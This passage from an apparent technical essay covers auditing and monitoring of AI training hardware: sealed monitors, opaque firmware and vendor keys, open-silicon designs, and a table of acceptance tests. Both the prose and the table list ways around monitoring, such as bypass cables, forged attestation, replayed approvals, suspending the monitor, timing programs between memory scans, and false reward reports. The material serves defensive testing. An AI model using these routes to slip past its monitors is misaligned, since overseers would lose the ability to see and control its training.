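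If the auditor brings a sealed machine and places it on the network path, the operator could still run another cable around it or train the model on servers the auditor doesn't know about. Mickens and colleagues propose in-person inspections for their own design, including checks for broken seals and added hardware. The auditor would need the same inspections and would also have to trace every cable out of the room.

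These problems are expensive, but an auditor can see whether a seal is broken, whereas nobody can inspect an ordinary server processor and confirm that it has no backdoor. Some of the firmware that enforces isolation is secret, such as Intel's MCHECK. Whoever holds the manufacturer's signing keys can also make a false monitor pass attestation, as Gloria Z explained. If the operator is a state with power over the chip maker, more inspections don't help. Opaque hardware and vendor-held keys are therefore arguably the hardest limit on outside auditing. Buying the monitoring hardware from the maker of the watched hardware increases dependence on that manufacturer, and Hardwareluxx points out that Nvidia supplies both in its own design.

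Supporters of open silicon reply that chip designs do not have to be secret. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, publishes the design of a security chip that checks firmware and protects keys. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra, an open design for a similar component that manufacturers can build into larger processors. Both sides of an audit can examine such a design before either relies on it. They could also generate the device's keys together, so that neither the manufacturer nor the operator could sign reports alone.

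An open design does not prove that the factory built the chip it describes. The auditor could have a laboratory take apart a random sample of chips, but this destroys them. If one chip in a batch of 20 is altered and the auditor inspects five, the chance of finding it is 25%. An open component inside a closed processor also leaves the rest of that processor's design secret.

Open silicon therefore suits the auditor's gateway and key store much better than the GPUs that run the model. The gateway and key store compare hashes and check signatures, so they can use small, slow chips that people can analyse completely. The auditor could place two gateways in a row, one chosen by each side, and let traffic through only if both approve. The operator would then have to compromise the auditor's device as well as its own. The auditor would still largely have to trust the GPUs' manufacturer about what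 happens inside them.

### Acceptance tests

Before relying on any of these arrangements, the company should test its own installation with harmless versions of the real attacks. It should repeat the tests after every firmware update or network change. In each test, the attacker starts with control of the training server, unless the table states otherwise.

| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Try every account and key from the training server on the monitor's machine, DPU and cloud account | None works |
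| Try to reconfigure the DPU or install firmware on it from the host | The DPU refuses both |
| Rebuild the monitor from its source code | The hash equals the one on the key server |
| Start a monitor with a changed threshold, then one with outdated firmware | The key server withholds the secrets both times |
| Send a harmless file without approval through every network port, including InfiniBand and the management port | The file never arrives |
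| Reuse yesterday's approval, then change one character in a new one | The gateway refuses both |
| Suspend the monitor | The gateway refuses every request once the last approval expires, and an alarm arrives |
| Run a harmless unapproved program for less time than the interval between memory scans | The monitor records it |
| Withhold one command or reward record | The checker reports the missing record |
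| Report a false reward to the training software | The company detects it before the next saved version of the weights |
| Order an emergency disconnection from the console | The training server loses its network within the agreed time |
| Have an outsider trace every cable from the server room | Every cable appears on the approved plan |
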